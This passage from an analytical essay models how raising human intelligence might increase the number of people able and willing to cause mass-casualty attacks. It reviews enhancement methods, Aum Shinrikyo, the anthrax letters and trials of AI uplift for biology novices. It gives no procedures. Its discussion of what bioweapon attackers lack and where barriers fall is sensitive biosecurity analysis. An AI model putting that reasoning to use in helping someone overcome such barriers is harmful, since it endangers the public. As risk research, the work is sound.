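The model uses a population of eight billion and a threshold four standard deviations above the mean, which corresponds to an IQ of 160. On a normal curve, about one person in 31,600 scores that high. The share willing is Bostrom's figure of one in a million. The model adds the same number of IQ points to everybody and leaves their motives unchanged.

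| Gain for everybody | People able to use the technology | Expected attackers | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 253,000 | 0.25 | 22% |
| 15 points | 10.8 million | 11 | Over 99.99% |
| 30 points | 182 million | 182 | Practically certain |

A gain of 15 points multiplies the number of able people by about 43. The next 15 points multiply it by a further 17, so 30 points produce a 720-fold increase. The multipliers are large because a normal curve thins out quickly at the extremes.

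These numbers are only illustrative. Nobody has measured the ability threshold for any such technology, and enhancement on this scale may not be achievable. The one-in-a-million figure may also be too high for the worst weapons. Bostrom observes that far fewer people would be willing to use nuclear weapons than to take part in malicious hacking, and presumably fewer still would want to kill billions. If the true rate were one in a hundred million, the three expected numbers would be 0.0025, 0.11 and 1.8, so the world would be fairly safe after the first gain but probably not after the second.

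### Varying the assumptions

The harder a technology is to use, the more a given gain in intelligence multiplies the number of people who can use it. If using it took an IQ of 130, 182 million people could already do so, and a gain of 15 points would multiply their number by seven. If it took an IQ of 175, five standard deviations above the mean, only about 2,300 people could do so now, and the same gain would raise this to 253,000, or 110 times as many.

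This suggests that enhancement might increase private discovery even more than it increases wider use, because inventing a method is usually harder than following one. Suppose that inventing a particular method requires an IQ of 175, and that one in 100,000 people at that level would invent and publish it. The chance that somebody publishes the method is about 2 per cent without enhancement and 92 per cent after a gain of 15 points. The 10.8 million people who would then have an IQ above 160 could use the published method.

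The estimate also assumes a normal curve. IQ scores follow one because test designers scale them that way, so their distribution is weak evidence of how the ability to build weapons varies among the most gifted people. A logistic distribution is also bell-shaped but has more people at the extremes. With the same mean and standard deviation, it puts 5.6 million people above the threshold of 160 before any enhancement. The expected number of attackers starts at 5.6, rises to about 35 with a gain of 15 points, and reaches 207 with a gain of 30. The first 15 points multiply the danger by about six, compared with 43 under the normal curve, because many more people are above the threshold to begin with. After a gain of 30 points, the two curves give similar results.

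An attacker may need more than intelligence. If only one able person in a hundred also has the training, money and equipment, every attacker count in the table falls by a factor of 100, but the multipliers stay the same. The multipliers would shrink if another requirement were in fixed supply. For example, if an attack were possible only from one of 10,000 laboratory posts, and people above the threshold already filled them all, wider use of enhancement would add no attackers.

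Ability usually changes the chance of success gradually, so a sharp threshold of ability is unrealistic. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models a biological attack as a chain of steps. At each step, the chance of success rises with the attacker's power along an S-shaped curve. Power follows a power law, with very many weak actors and a few extremely strong ones. The paper found that if an attack occurred, the perpetrator would probably be a powerful actor, even though weak ones are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely source.

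The number of steps matters because the chances of completing each one multiply. Someone with a one-in-ten chance at each step would complete ten steps once in ten billion attempts, but two steps once in a hundred. If enhancement raised the chance at each step to one in two, success over ten steps would become about ten million times more likely, but would still happen only once in about a thousand attempts. Success over two steps would happen once in four. If intelligence didn't help with one of the steps, such as obtaining a controlled material, that step would limit everyone, however intelligent they became.

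Access to enhancement would probably be unequal, and the risk depends heavily on who gets it. If a random tenth of humanity gained 15 points, there would be about 1.3 expected attackers, five times as many as without enhancement. If instead the 80 million people in the top 1 per cent gained 15 points, there would be 11, the same number as if everybody had gained them. This is because 15 points lift a person past 160 only if they already score above 145, and everyone who does is in the top 1 per cent. Giving 30 points to everyone who scores below 130, almost 98 per cent of humanity, would move nobody past the threshold. On this model, the danger comes mostly from enhancing people who are already very able, though a gradual threshold would make this result less clear-cut.

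The model also assumes that ability and willingness are unrelated. If more intelligent people are less inclined to mass murder, the danger grows less than the number of able people does. Willingness would have to fall 43-fold, to about one in 43 million, to cancel the effect of the first 15-point gain, and 720-fold to cancel the effect of the full 30 points. Even if willingness fell tenfold for every 15 points, which would be an enormous change in human motives, the expected number of attackers would rise from 0.25 to 1.1 after the first gain and 1.8 after the second.

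### How many attackers devastation would take

The probability of devastation depends on both the expected number of attackers and how much damage each could do, and nobody knows the second. Bostrom considers a future technology that would make it easy for an average person to kill at least a million people. He thinks such a technology would be about equally likely to let that person kill one million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive (a log-uniform prior). Devastation in his sense begins at about 1.2 billion deaths, so it could take anywhere from 1,200 attackers, if each killed a million people, to just one.

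Bostrom uses this prior to estimate that persuading half of the apocalyptic residual to change their minds would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent. Persuading them would prevent devastation only if the number of attackers needed to cause it lay between the original number and half of it. A factor of two covers about 0.3 of a tenfold step, which is 5 to 10 per cent of the total probability if the uncertainty spans three to six tenfold steps.

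For the same reason, the risk rises less than proportionally with the number of able people. If one attacker could cause anywhere from a million to eight billion deaths, the uncertainty spans 3.9 factors of ten, and each doubling of the number of attackers adds about 8 percentage points to the risk of devastation. The expected numbers in the table then give a risk of about 5 per cent without enhancement, 47 per cent with a gain of 15 points and 79 per cent with a gain of 30. The 30-point gain therefore multiplies the number of attackers by 720 and the risk by about 16, which is still a very large increase. The risk grows more slowly than the number of attackers partly because it cannot exceed 100 per cent.

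Bostrom's figure of 5 to 10 per cent applies only when there are many potential attackers. Without enhancement, the expected number is 0.25, so the risk depends mostly on whether there is one at all. Halving the residual would then almost halve the risk, from about 5 per cent to 2.6. After a gain of 30 points, it would lower the risk only from 79 per cent to 71. Bostrom similarly says that changing people's preferences could help while the empowered actors are still a small, definable group.

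### Sotos's model of how long civilizations last

The threshold model gives the number of attackers but not how soon they would act. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the physician John Sotos (2017) estimates how long a civilization able to communicate across interstellar space would survive once many of its members could destroy it. In his model, E is the number of individuals, groups or states that possess a means of ending civilization, and P is the chance that any one of them uses it in a given year. Sotos assumes that they act independently and that the first use ends the civilization. The chance of surviving for y years is then (1 − P) raised to the power E × y, and the median survival time is about 0.7 divided by E × P.

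To see how large E might become, Sotos counted the names on scientific articles about genetic techniques in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. About 1.56 million distinct names appeared between 2008 and 2015, nearly 180,000 of them on five or more articles. He treats these people as a pool of competence, but acknowledges that far fewer were engineering organisms. He supposes that a few innovations give 10,000 people the means to end civilization, and that each person has a one-in-ten-million chance of doing so in any year. Under these assumptions, civilization's median survival time is about 700 years, but there is a 1 per cent chance that it ends within the first ten.

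Sotos expects new inventions to raise E. Enhancement would also raise it, and his formula shows what the threshold model might imply over time. Suppose that one person in a million would use the technology at some point in an adult life of 50 years, which makes P one in 50 million per year. With 253,000 able people, the median survival time is about 140 years. It falls to about three years after a gain of 15 points and to ten weeks after a gain of 30. If the number of able people instead grew gradually from its unenhanced level, by 10 per cent a year, the median would be about 27 years.

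These times are so short largely because a single act is enough to end civilization in this model. E includes only people with what Sotos calls the "full stack", the ability to obtain a weapon and deliver it on the necessary scale. For nuclear weapons, he puts E at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia, even though the designs are comparatively well known. Raising everyone's intelligence would not by itself give anyone else an arsenal. Effective defences would also lower E.

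P covers accidents and folly as well as malice, so a more intelligent population might reduce it by making fewer mistakes. Civilization would survive longer only if P fell by a larger factor than E rose. Sotos also considers a person who acquires the skill in order to end civilization. That person's P is 1, and the civilization's survival time drops to zero. This case is a serious problem for any model that treats ability and willingness as independent, because people who already want to cause destruction would have a motive to seek enhancement.

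An earlier model by Joshua Cooper implies that devastation in Bostrom's sense would come almost immediately, although its average lifespan for civilization, 8,000 years in Sotos's summary, appears much more reassuring. Sotos reports that the model gives each of ten billion people a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills about half the population, which works out to a thousand releases a year at the beginning. Cooper counted humanity as surviving until fewer than 4,000 people were left, so most of the 8,000 years must come after the population has shrunk to a small remnant.

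### Nielsen's two curves

Nielsen illustrates the same worry with a graph that has no numbers. As humanity understands the world better, one curve rises to show the good that an ordinary individual or small group can do, and another falls to show the harm. Recipes for ruin begin where the harm curve crosses a line marking catastrophe. Nielsen expects artificial superintelligence to put a kink in the curves by speeding up research. The effect of wider use is harder to show on his graph, because ordinary individuals would become able to do more harm without any advance in humanity's understanding. He does mention that augmenting human intelligence, which some people recommend as a defence against superintelligence, may create new risks of misuse.

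Nielsen then raises an objection to his own graph. Over the past four centuries, science and technology have greatly increased what individuals can do, yet violence between people has declined and life has become safer. One common explanation is that empathy, cooperation and institutions have improved fast enough to outweigh the growth in individual power. He therefore draws a second graph, in which an individual's effective ability to do harm fluctuates but never rises sharply.

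This is evidence against assuming that people's motives and institutions stay the same while their abilities grow. But nobody discovered a recipe for ruin during those centuries, so a lone murderer could kill dozens of people, not millions. A society can become much safer on average while a few people remain as willing to kill as ever, and for the worst weapons those few are the ones who matter. Nielsen describes his graphs as "heuristic intuition pumps, not rigorous models". He also thinks it is better to ask how vulnerable the world is than whether it is vulnerable, since vulnerability varies by degree and changes with technology and institutions.

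## How large, fast and widespread enhancement could be

In the threshold model, everybody on Earth gains 15 or 30 IQ points at once. No existing method can do that. Most proposed methods would work slowly, reach few people, or help only children not yet born. The danger depends heavily on these limits, because they determine how much warning society gets and how many people change at the same time.

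### Gradual and sudden gains

IQ scores have already risen without anyone planning it. According to *SRG 4*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, they went up by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, though the trend may be ending. Suggested causes of this rise, called the Flynn effect, include better nutrition, smaller families and less exposure to lead. At three points a decade, scores rise 15 points in 50 years, which is the smaller of the two gains in the threshold model.

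No catastrophe followed, but this is weak evidence that such a gain is safe. Nobody had a recipe for ruin at the time, as was also true during Nielsen's centuries of declining violence, and general reasoning ability may have improved less than test scores did. At that pace, though, laws, police forces and public-health systems also have decades to change.

A large gain delivered quickly to adults would leave governments no time to respond. People who already had laboratory training, money or a motive to do harm would become far more capable within months, before anybody had seen how an enhanced population behaves. If children were enhanced instead, it would be about two decades before the first of them could build dangerous technology. In that time, governments could watch how they turned out, prepare defences, or stop the programme.

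### Drugs

A pill would be the easiest form of enhancement to spread and to reverse, because it could reach adults around the world within a few years and its effects would usually fade once people stopped taking it. But no known drug has nearly a large enough effect. According to a comment under *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, current drugs do nothing significant "beyond alertness". *SRG 4* reports that Bostrom was also doubtful about drugs. The most hopeful guess in those notes comes from the independent researcher Gwern Branwen, who would not be surprised if creatine, a common food supplement, gave ordinary people three extra IQ points.

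Curing deficiencies has a similar effect. Participants in the same reading group estimated that treating iodine deficiency adds three or four points, and that the fall in lead levels in the United States between the late 1970s and early 1990s added perhaps five. These gains go mainly to people held back by poor conditions, so they do little to raise the highest levels of ability.

In his *Overview*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen speculates that some signalling molecules might switch an adult brain back to a childlike capacity for learning. He admits that he hasn't studied the idea enough to know whether it makes sense. A drug that did this would produce a large gain quickly, but nobody has shown that such molecules exist.

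### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection is the only genetic method of enhancement that people can buy. A couple undergoing in vitro fertilization (IVF) produces several embryos, and a laboratory reads the DNA in a few cells from each. A company then calculates a polygenic score for each embryo, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait. The parents use the scores to choose which embryo to implant. The procedure doesn't alter DNA, so the child is one the couple might have had anyway.

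The average gain depends on the number of embryos and on how widely their predicted IQs vary:

expected gain = lead of the best embryo, in standard deviations × standard deviation of predicted IQ among the embryos

*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) contains the best-known table of IQ gains from embryo selection. According to the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), they simulated ten million couples and assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points among a couple's embryos. The best of ten random draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the top embryo of ten gains 11.5 points. The same calculation gives a gain of about 4 points for the best of two, 19 for the best of 100 and 24 for the best of 1,000. Returns diminish quickly because each extra embryo is less likely to beat the best one so far.

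The table is now mostly of historical interest because it assumed a far better predictor than anyone had in 2014. Estimates based on real scores were much lower. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Gwern used data from 2016 and 2017 to calculate a gain of about 3 points from ten embryos, and 9 with the best score that common genetic variants could support. After he allowed for embryos lost to failed implantation, miscarriage and other causes, his estimate for two groups of IVF patients was only 0.4 to 0.7 points. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), a study in *Cell*, estimated an average gain of about 2.5 points.

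Companies now claim larger gains. In 2025 Herasight began selling a predictor that gives a gain of 6 to 9 IQ points, according to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. In September 2026 its competitor Nucleus Genomics advertised "14 IQ points". Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) traces that figure to the gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. The relevant comparison is with an average embryo, and on that basis the company's own figures give a gain of about 7 points from ten embryos and 5 from five. They imply a standard deviation of about 4.6 points among embryos, well below the 7.5 that Shulman and Bostrom assumed.

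Critics and companies disagree less about the average gain than the tone of their dispute suggests. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical essay, calculates a gain of 6 IQ points from selecting among ten embryos, with a plateau beyond that. It notes that one person's scores on two tests taken a month apart differ by 8 points on average. The University of Melbourne's *Want a tall, smart child?* puts the gain at "perhaps a few IQ points" and calls the predictions extremely uncertain. That uncertainty gives parents good reason to doubt what they are buying, but it matters less to the risk from a whole population, where individual errors largely average out.

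American clinics already offer polygenic embryo screening. WAER (2026), a public radio station, reports that some companies predict only disease, while Herasight also predicts height, longevity and IQ. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* describes a woman who paid Nucleus about $10,000, mainly in the hope of having a healthy baby. But the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that doctors should not yet use polygenic screening, Freedom Bunker reports. In September 2026 an advertising watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it can accurately identify which embryo will be smartest, and the company said it would appeal.

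British law is stricter and lets clinics test embryos only for serious conditions that the regulator has approved. But tests can reveal more than doctors need, and Ilic (2026) asks in *Embryo testing* what limits to set. According to an opinion article in Live Science (2026), there is no agreed standard for when the science is accurate enough to use.

Even without legal limits, embryo selection would spread slowly. It requires IVF, which is expensive and unpleasant, and Gwern doubts that more than about 10 per cent of Americans would ever use it. *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* also explains that polygenic scores predict best in populations similar to the one used to build them, and Nucleus tested its score on siblings of European ancestry. A child born from an embryo chosen in 2026 will turn 25 in about 2052, and generational turnover will not replace most of the adult population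 until late in the century.

A gain of 7 points for a tenth of the population almost exactly matches the example in the *FAQ* on weak amplification, in which scores of 160 and above became about 1.6 times as common. That is a real change, but people would have most of a century to adjust to it. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* likewise predicts in its abstract that the effects over 50 years will be significant but "likely not drastic".

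### Repeated selection and gene editing

According to the same abstract, eggs and sperm grown from stem cells could produce very large changes. A single couple could use them to make hundreds of embryos. With the spread that Nucleus claims, the best of 1,000 embryos would gain about 15 points. Gwern is more optimistic and thinks hundreds of embryos might give 15 to 30.

A more powerful use is iterated embryo selection, which Carl Shulman first described in its current form in 2009, according to *Iterated embryo selection*. Technicians would select the best embryos, turn their stem cells into new eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and repeat. Each round would take six months or less, so a laboratory could complete many generations in a few years. If every round added the 11.5 points in the 2014 table, three rounds would add 34 points and five would add 57. But the gain from each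 round would shrink as selection used up the variation among the original donors.

Nobody can yet make working human eggs or sperm this way. *Female Reproductive System Assembloids in Health and Disease*, a review from September 2026, reports that researchers have produced egg-like cells in some experiments, but no functional ones. Parents might also dislike that the child would be less closely related to them, because the laboratory would need many donors to avoid inbreeding. But the laboratory could spread its costs over many children.

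Gene editing would change an embryo's DNA. It requires knowing which variants cause a difference, whereas a polygenic score can predict well without that knowledge. Each edit adds very little and may damage the cell. When Gwern reviewed the field, researchers could make only a few edits at once, far fewer than strong enhancement would need.

Benson-Tilsen is confident that some form of germline engineering (changes made before birth that later generations can inherit) "will work". He calculates that existing genetic scores explain more than 12 per cent of the variation in IQ, a correlation of about one third. If a laboratory could build a genome that scored 10 standard deviations above average, the child's IQ should rise by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points.

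He is an advocate who appeals for donors in the same essay, and he labels the figures in its summary table "made-up". His 50-point estimate extrapolates from people whose scores lie within a few standard deviations of the average, and nobody knows whether the relationship holds at 10 standard deviations. He considers the main bottleneck to be the unsolved problem of giving a cell the right chemical marks on its DNA. These marks control which genes are active, and without the right ones the cell will not develop into a healthy child.

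If germline engineering succeeded, it would matter even if few people used it. About 130 million babies are born each year. Suppose 1 per cent of them gained 50 IQ points and their scores varied as much as other people's. About a quarter of this group, or 330,000 people, would have an IQ above 160. That is more from a single year's births than the 253,000 in the whole world on the threshold model. Society would have about 20 years' notice, but the change would be abrupt once these children grew up. It would also be hard to reverse, because enhanced people would pass some of the genetic advantage to their children even if a government stopped new procedures.

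### Changing adult brains

Methods that work on adults would avoid the wait for a new generation to grow up. One proposal is to edit the genes in a living person's brain cells, and the edits would probably be permanent. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for the gain is two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points, which would count as strong enhancement. But the editing tools would have to reach a vast number of cells without damaging their DNA. Many of the relevant genes also matter mainly while the brain is growing, so changing them later would have less effect.

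Brain implants are further from producing a general gain. Bostrom doubted their promise because surgery is risky and because eyes and ears already bring in more information than the brain can easily use. Benson-Tilsen is more interested in using electrodes to connect distant parts of one brain, or two people's brains. He estimates that a major effect on problem-solving would take more than a million connections. Current implants provide fewer than ten thousand, and electrodes now kill more neurons than they record. Surgeons could switch off or remove an implant but could not undo the damage from putting it in. Implants would also spread much more slowly than a drug because each recipient would need an operation.

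People would still need time to become experts after a sudden gain in ability. In the discussion under *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, one participant estimates that an adult who gained two standard deviations might still need about ten years to master a new field. This would delay attackers who were starting from nothing, but it would be little protection against people who already had the training.

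### Emulating a brain

Whole brain emulation would mean scanning a human brain and simulating it on a computer. It stretches the idea of enhancement, since the original person might gain nothing, but it could add capable minds faster than any other route. An emulation would not need to grow up, could run faster than a living brain if the hardware allowed, and could have as many copies as there were computers to run them. An operator could switch an emulation off, though that might amount to killing someone.

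Benson-Tilsen thinks brain emulation is harder and riskier than the other routes. Thinking depends on both fast and slow processes in neurons, and scientists understand those that take less than a second much better than the slower ones. Engineers might fill the gaps with guesses and end up with a mind whose values differ from those of the person they scanned. Forecasts of when emulation will arrive are little more than guesses. One commenter on his essay cites a prediction market that gave a 48 per cent chance of emulation by 2039, and another replies that such markets are weak evidence about anything more than a year away.

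### What a superintelligence could change

We can only conjecture about what a superintelligence could do with these methods. It might work out which genetic variants matter, how to give a cell the right chemical marks, and how to deliver edits safely throughout an adult brain. These are problems of knowledge and technique, so a far more capable researcher could plausibly solve them much faster than people can. It might also design cheap treatments, run the factories that make them, and teach newly enhanced people in far less than ten years.

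Methods that work on adults would speed up enhancement the most, because children would still take time to grow up. A process that would otherwise take most of a century might then take a few years, or however long people took to accept the treatment. Some would refuse it. A technology may also go unused even when it is technically possible. Gwern observes that everyone expected human cloning long ago and that, as far as anyone knows, it has never happened.

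The upper limit is even less certain. Nautilus' *Super Intelligent Humans Are Coming* notes that breeders have changed some domesticated plants and animals by as much as 30 standard deviations. It speculates about human IQs above 1,000, but concedes that such scores may be meaningless. A gain of 30 IQ points for most adults would be enough for the argument about vulnerability.

### Which routes could produce a large shift

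Known drugs, better nutrition and a single round of embryo selection cannot produce strong enhancement, though they could raise average ability over decades, as the Flynn effect may have done. Iterated selection or extensive germline editing could produce strong enhancement if scientists learn to make healthy eggs, sperm or embryos from engineered cells. *HIA and X-risk part 2*, an essay on the dangers of amplification, considers such genetic methods the most likely route and expects that most or all people now alive would gain little, so the danger would arrive with a new generation.

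Raising adults' cognitive ability substantially within a few years would require safe gene editing throughout the brain, a drug far stronger than any now known, or much better implants. It would also require a way to deliver the enhancement to hundreds of millions of people. Brain emulation could have a comparable effect without changing any living person. None of these technologies is close to working in 2026, so the argument about sudden enhancement mostly applies to a world where a superintelligence, or a long period of human research, has already solved the hardest technical problems.

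## Whether lack of intelligence is what stops attackers now

Making people more intelligent increases the number of possible attackers only if a lack of intelligence is what stops attackers now. This is an assumption of the threshold model, but real attackers also need many other things. A shortage is a "binding constraint" if easing it alone would let more attackers succeed.

### What a would-be mass killer lacks

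Higher intelligence would help with some of an attacker's needs much more than with others.

| What an attacker needs | What higher intelligence could do |
|---|---|
| Ideas | Supply many of them, including methods that nobody has published |
| Scientific understanding | Supply it faster, from books and papers that anyone can read |
| Tacit knowledge | Shorten the practice needed, but not replace it |
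| Materials | Very little where a material is scarce and governments control it |
| Money | Help somewhat, since able people tend to earn more |
| Helpers | Reduce the number needed, if one person can master several fields |
| Secrecy | Prevent careless mistakes, though investigators might be cleverer too |
| Time | Speed up learning and planning, but not the experiments themselves |

These needs affect one another. An attacker who works alone has no accomplices to give the plan away, but must have every skill the attack requires. Buying equipment saves effort but leaves records.

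The rarity of attacks doesn't show which need is hardest to meet. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports predictions by several senior US public figures and political scientists that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. No biological or nuclear attack on that scale has followed. In *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, the physician Adalja (2015) writes that audiences almost always ask him why nobody has carried out a large attack if biological weapons are so easy to make, and that his answer doesn't usually satisfy even him. Perhaps the people who want to carry out such an attack can't, or hardly anyone wants to, or guns and bombs serve most killers well enough. The few groups and individuals who did try are more informative.

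### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo had more of what an attacker needs than any other terrorist group known to have pursued biological weapons. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues studied its weapons programmes in detail for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), partly by interviewing members in prison. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, reports in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the sect had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had gone on to doctoral studies in virology. Another senior member was a medical doctor. The group also had a motive, because its leader, Shoko Asahara, had come to believe it should hasten the apocalypse.

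In the early 1990s, members of Aum Shinrikyo repeatedly released what they hoped was botulinum toxin or anthrax in and around Tokyo. As far as anyone knows, nobody fell ill. One member reportedly slipped into a production tank, nearly drowned, and showed no sign of poisoning. Bleek thinks the group most likely never had a dangerous strain of either microbe. Even if it had, he expects the group would have failed at one of several later stages.

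The chemical programme did much better. The sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people and injured more than 6,000. When he presented the findings, former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig said the difference was that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas biology needs "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

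Besides lack of practice, the way Aum Shinrikyo was run and its fear of being caught held back its weapons work. According to the study's main observations, reprinted in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011), the leaders did most of the weapons work themselves, which kept the secret but cut them off from people with useful skills. The hierarchy gave money and power to people with poor judgement. The police were remarkably lax, yet even occasional enforcement disrupted the work. Bleek reports that after officers arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase in 1990, the group expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. It also chose not to order microbes from legitimate collections, presumably because someone might trace them.

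More intelligent people might have avoided some of these failures. The group tested its supposed toxin on mice, saw no effect, and released it anyway. Members searched Nikola Tesla's archive for plans for an earthquake machine. Bleek blames the failure as much on bungling as on the difficulty of the task, and warns that a future group may be less inept.

But someone who could begin a doctorate in virology was presumably well above average intelligence. The group had isolated or killed dissidents, so a cleverer scientist who saw that a project was hopeless might have kept quiet. Asahara eventually concluded from the failures that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

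Danzig and colleagues take little comfort from Aum's failures, because the group kept going after accidents and disappointments and eventually succeeded with sarin. Persistence gives people time to learn, and more intelligent people would probably learn more from each failure. Aum's biological programme is therefore some evidence that intelligence matters, but the programme failed in so many ways that fixing any one of them would probably not have been enough.

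### The anthrax letters

In autumn 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax for many years at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial. A panel of the US National Research Council later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

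If the FBI was right, Ivins did alone what a rich organisation with thousands of members could not. He had long practice, a well-equipped laboratory and authorised access to the material. A much more intelligent outsider would have had none of these advantages. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) similarly treats insiders as a separate kind of risk because they can bypass the checks meant to stop everyone else.

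Enhancement could eventually qualify more people for jobs like Ivins's, but the number of those jobs wouldn't grow unless governments and companies expanded the laboratories. Comparing Ivins with Aum's scientists can't isolate the effect of intelligence, because he differed from them in practice, access and equipment. His alleged crime was also very far from devastating civilization.

### Tacit knowledge and organisation

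Much larger programmes than Aum's have struggled too. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), by the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, argues that success depends heavily on intangible factors such as organisation, management and the social environment. Adalja notes that the book draws on the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African state programmes as well as Aum. Bioweapons work involves living organisms, which often behave unpredictably. Teams build up knowledge of how to handle them, and people pass it on by working together. Secrecy makes it harder for a covert programme to learn from its own members in this way.

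*Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development* comes to a similar conclusion from a case study of a former production plant in Kazakhstan. Its central claim is that money, recipes, equipment and buildings are not enough, because some of the necessary skill exists only in the experience of the people who worked there.

On this view, raising a newcomer's IQ by 30 points would help much less than some years in an experienced team. But states wanted weapons that armies could store and rely on, so their difficulties may exaggerate those of a terrorist who needed a weapon to work only once.

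Scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, think that people put too much trust in this barrier. In Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*,

 they separate skills that a beginner can pick up quickly from judgement that takes years. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it. Carrying out a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and adapting one to local conditions takes months to years. Diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience. They add that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, so basic competence is hardly rare.

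The dispute is about whether a catastrophic attack requires expert judgement or only basic skills. Jia and colleagues say that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basics, a claim that nobody can responsibly test in public. If they are right, intelligence is not much of a barrier even now, because ordinary students learn the basics. If expert judgement is necessary, enhancement might matter more. Working out why an experiment failed is partly a reasoning problem, so a more intelligent person might learn to do it much faster. But experts also recognise problems because they have seen hundreds of failed experiments, and an intelligent newcomer would lack that experience.

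Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also think the barrier is overrated. They cite the Norwegian ultranationalist Anders Behring Breivik, who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make the explosive for his 2011 attack. His case fits Danzig's view that recipes help a great deal in chemistry, but it is weak evidence about biology. Breivik's manifesto also advocated biological weapons, but Bleek notes that no evidence has emerged that he obtained any.

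Automation and commercial services might make the dispute less important. Companies already sell many laboratory procedures as services, and machines can perform others. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn written requests into molecular biology experiments and run the equipment. Turner thinks such laboratories reduce the skill their users need. But people still built and configured AutoDNA, prepared its supplies, dealt with some breakdowns and interpreted some of the results. The provider now needs the skill that the customer used to need, and the provider can refuse a request.

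If machines took over most of the manual work, deciding what to ask for would become a larger part of the task, and intelligence would matter more. If AI also made those decisions, a user would need neither practice nor unusual intelligence.

### Laboratory studies with novices

Nobody has tested whether raising people's intelligence makes them better at laboratory work. The nearest experiments test whether novices do better at biology with help from AI systems. They offer indirect evidence on whether more understanding can make up for a lack of practice.

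Understanding helps a great deal when the whole task is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave eight sets of difficult biology problems to 57 novices, ten of whom had no background in science or engineering. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The AI systems often did better working alone than with the novices.

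The largest study at the laboratory bench produced a very different result. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on harmless tasks that imitated the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to AI systems and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. Four people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent).

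So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. People with AI generally got further through the procedures, and 69 per cent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI system, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual technique by watching someone do it.

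A much smaller pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory provides weak evidence of a benefit. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. In early trials, however, a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice repeatedly gave volunteers instructions to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. Ten people are also too few to establish that AI helped, and experts gave hints to anyone who was stuck.

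*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined participants' notebooks and conversations from the larger trial and found that many novices had failed before lack of practice could matter. On one task, 60 people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials. Only 29 of them used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. The other 31 had made a wrong choice that they could have avoided through correct reasoning alone, and the AI systems had often given them bad advice. According to the paper, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

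If better reasoning had led all 60 to choose correctly, and they had then done as well at the bench as the 29 who did, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That would have roughly doubled the success rate, but most people would still have failed. This rough estimate may be too high, since people who choose well may also be better with their hands. It also covers only one task, and the gain could multiply over a chain of tasks that each required a similar choice.

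The trial also provides a little direct evidence about intelligence, because the researchers measured participants' nonverbal reasoning, which IQ tests cover.

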